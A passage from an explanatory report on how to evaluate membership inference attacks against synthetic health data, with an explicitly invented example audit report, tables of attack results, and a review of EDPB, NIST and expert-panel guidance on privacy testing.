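Evaluators must also choose which people to test. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports the recommendations of an expert panel after three rounds of voting. One is to calculate vulnerability for all records, not just a pre-selected "vulnerable" subset, because the selection may miss people at even greater risk. This is sound in principle but hard to follow when an attack takes hours per person. A reasonable compromise is to test a random sample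 and a set of isolated records, and report the results separately. If none of 100 randomly chosen people is exposed, the share exposed in the whole dataset is probably below 3%.

An evaluator with several attacks and several targets can use one attack for all targets, chosen by its average score, or the best attack for each target. Choosing per target often finds more leakage, because someone with an extreme hospital bill and someone with an odd combination of diagnoses may need different features. It is also far more vulnerable to luck. With 12 independent attacks, 100 safe targets and 100 test cases per target, choosing one attack by its average test score gives an expected result of 0.508, since luck mostly averages out across the targets. Choosing the best test score for each target gives an average of 0.58, and adding more targets doesn't reduce it.

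Choosing the configuration for each person on validation data solves this problem and matches what some attackers can do. An attacker with shadow generators can practise on the target and see which configuration works. An attacker who has only one published table has no labelled examples for that person, so they must pick an attack in advance and cannot plan to achieve the per-person maximum.

### An invented example report

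The following report and its numbers are made up. A hospital wants to publish a synthetic version of a table with 1,000 patients and 14 columns. The evaluator tries 12 configurations on 40 target patients. Each entry gives the training, validation and test accuracy, averaged over the targets.

| Classifier | Naive features | Histogram | Counting queries | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.55 / 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.74 / 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.83 / 0.57 / 0.57 |
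| Random forest | 0.78 / 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.86 / 0.55 / 0.55 | **0.88 / 0.61 / 0.60** | 0.90 / 0.59 / 0.59 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.58 / 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.58 / 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.52 / 0.52 |

The evaluator chose the configuration in bold based on its validation accuracy. The other eleven test accuracies are included for information and did not affect the choice.

| Item | Entry |
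|---|---|
| Generator | Bayesian network, no differential privacy |
| Attacker's knowledge | All 14 attributes of the target, the generator's code and settings, and 30,000 reference records, but not the trained generator |
| Targets | 20 random patients and 20 isolated ones |
| Splits | 1,000 shadow generators for attack training, 400 for validation and 1,000 for testing, from three disjoint pools of 10,000 reference records |
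| Datasets per generator | One, with each target in a random half of the training sets |
| Chosen configuration | Random forest with 500 trees and at least 10 examples per final group, reading all 364 counting queries on three attributes |
| Average test accuracy | 0.60 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.61, from resampling whole generators) |
| Random targets | Accuracy 0.53 (0.52 to 0.54), TPR 13% at 10% FPR |
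| Isolated targets | Accuracy 0.67 (0.66 to 0.68), TPR 38% at 10% FPR |
| Targets detected after correction for 40 tests | 6 of 20 random, 18 of 20 isolated |
| Most exposed target | Accuracy 0.91 (0.88 to 0.94, corrected for 40 targets) |
| Best configuration for each target, chosen on validation data | Average test accuracy 0.61 |
| Negative control, labels permuted by generator | Accuracy 0.50 (0.49 to 0.51) |
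| Positive control, target's record copied into half of the "in" datasets | Accuracy 0.74, where a perfect attack would reach 0.75 |

The gap between 0.88 and 0.60 shows that the forest partly memorised its examples, so more shadow generators would probably strengthen the attack. The evaluator reports no result at a false positive rate of 1%, because the test includes only about 500 "out" datasets per target.

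| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker with this knowledge can detect the most exposed patient with about 91% accuracy | Yes, if presence and absence are equally likely beforehand | The test data were new, and the interval allows for picking the highest of 40 |
| This attack exposes the isolated targets more than the random ones | Yes | 0.67 and 0.53 have intervals that are far apart |
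| An attacker can identify 60% of patients | No | 0.60 is an accuracy, and half the targets are deliberately unusual |
| Typical patients are safe | No | The attack detected 6 of 20, and a better one might detect more |
| The table the hospital is about to publish exposes this patient with 91% accuracy | No | The figure averages over generators trained on many different samples |
| Random forests with counting queries are the best attack on Bayesian networks | No | The evaluator tried 12 configurations on one hospital's data |

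The report also doesn't establish that an insurer could use the attack this successfully. The insurer may not have the generator's code and may start from very different odds. Suppose the attack on the most exposed patient has a true positive rate of 91% and a false positive rate of 9%, and the insurer initially puts the chance that this person was in the data at 1%. After the attack outputs "member", the chance rises to only about 9%, far below the 91% true positive rate. That is still a large increase, and harmful if the insurer acts on it.

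### What official guidance asks for

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out how the EU's national data protection authorities should assess a claim that an AI model is anonymous. The likelihood of extracting or obtaining personal data must be insignificant "for any data subject", taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Under this wording, an average over records is not enough, since one exposed patient would defeat the claim.

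The opinion lists membership inference among the attacks that a developer's tests could cover. The EDPB also says that passing tests against widely known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. Ideally, the developer's documentation should record who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, along with the results. The example report would include most of this. But the opinion's discussion of anonymity has no rule about classifiers, features or selection, and the EDPB calls its list of measures non-prescriptive.

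The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226; Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) to help practitioners understand differentially private software and the common ways it goes wrong. The 2023 draft by Near and Darais, which they describe as a first step towards standards, has sections on synthetic data, threat models and implementation problems, but none devoted to testing with attacks. The draft is useful for judging a claimed ε but offers little help in choosing an attack.

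Pilgram and colleagues come closest to the subject, because their framework directly covers membership tests on synthetic tables. They recommend such tests even for differentially private data unless ε is close to zero, and they advise against using similarity measures alone. They ask evaluators of a trained generator to report results both for individual synthetic datasets and across several. The panel did not recommend a specific attack, and it left the choice of performance measure to future research.

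Many metrics assume that the attacker knows every attribute of the target, but this may not produce the highest risk estimate. In a simulation by Pilgram and colleagues, the estimated membership risk fell on average as the metric used more attributes. A real attacker can ignore unhelpful attributes, so knowing more can't reduce the best achievable success. The extra attributes probably diluted the signal, as irrelevant features do for k-nearest neighbours. Pilgram and colleagues recommend basing the metric on the attributes an attacker is likely to know, which makes the assumption about the attacker's knowledge explicit, but an evaluator should still try smaller subsets of those attributes.

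Their advice on the F1 score needs similar care. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 depends on the share of members in the test, so the panel recommends reporting it relative to an attacker who guesses without the synthetic data. But this can hide a real leak. The attack in the first worked example of this report found 70 of 100 members and wrongly flagged 40 of 100 non-members, for an advantage of 0.30. Its F1 is 140/210, or 0.67. Always answering "member" gives the same F1, 200/300, so the attack appears no better than that guess. The panel was undecided about a proposed threshold of 0.2 for relative F1, so a result below 0.2 shouldn't count as a pass.

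A data holder could therefore follow the published advice on membership testing, run one badly chosen attack, and get a reassuringly low estimate of leakage. Until the guidance covers attack selection, reviewers should ask for the full table of configurations and the rule used to choose among them.
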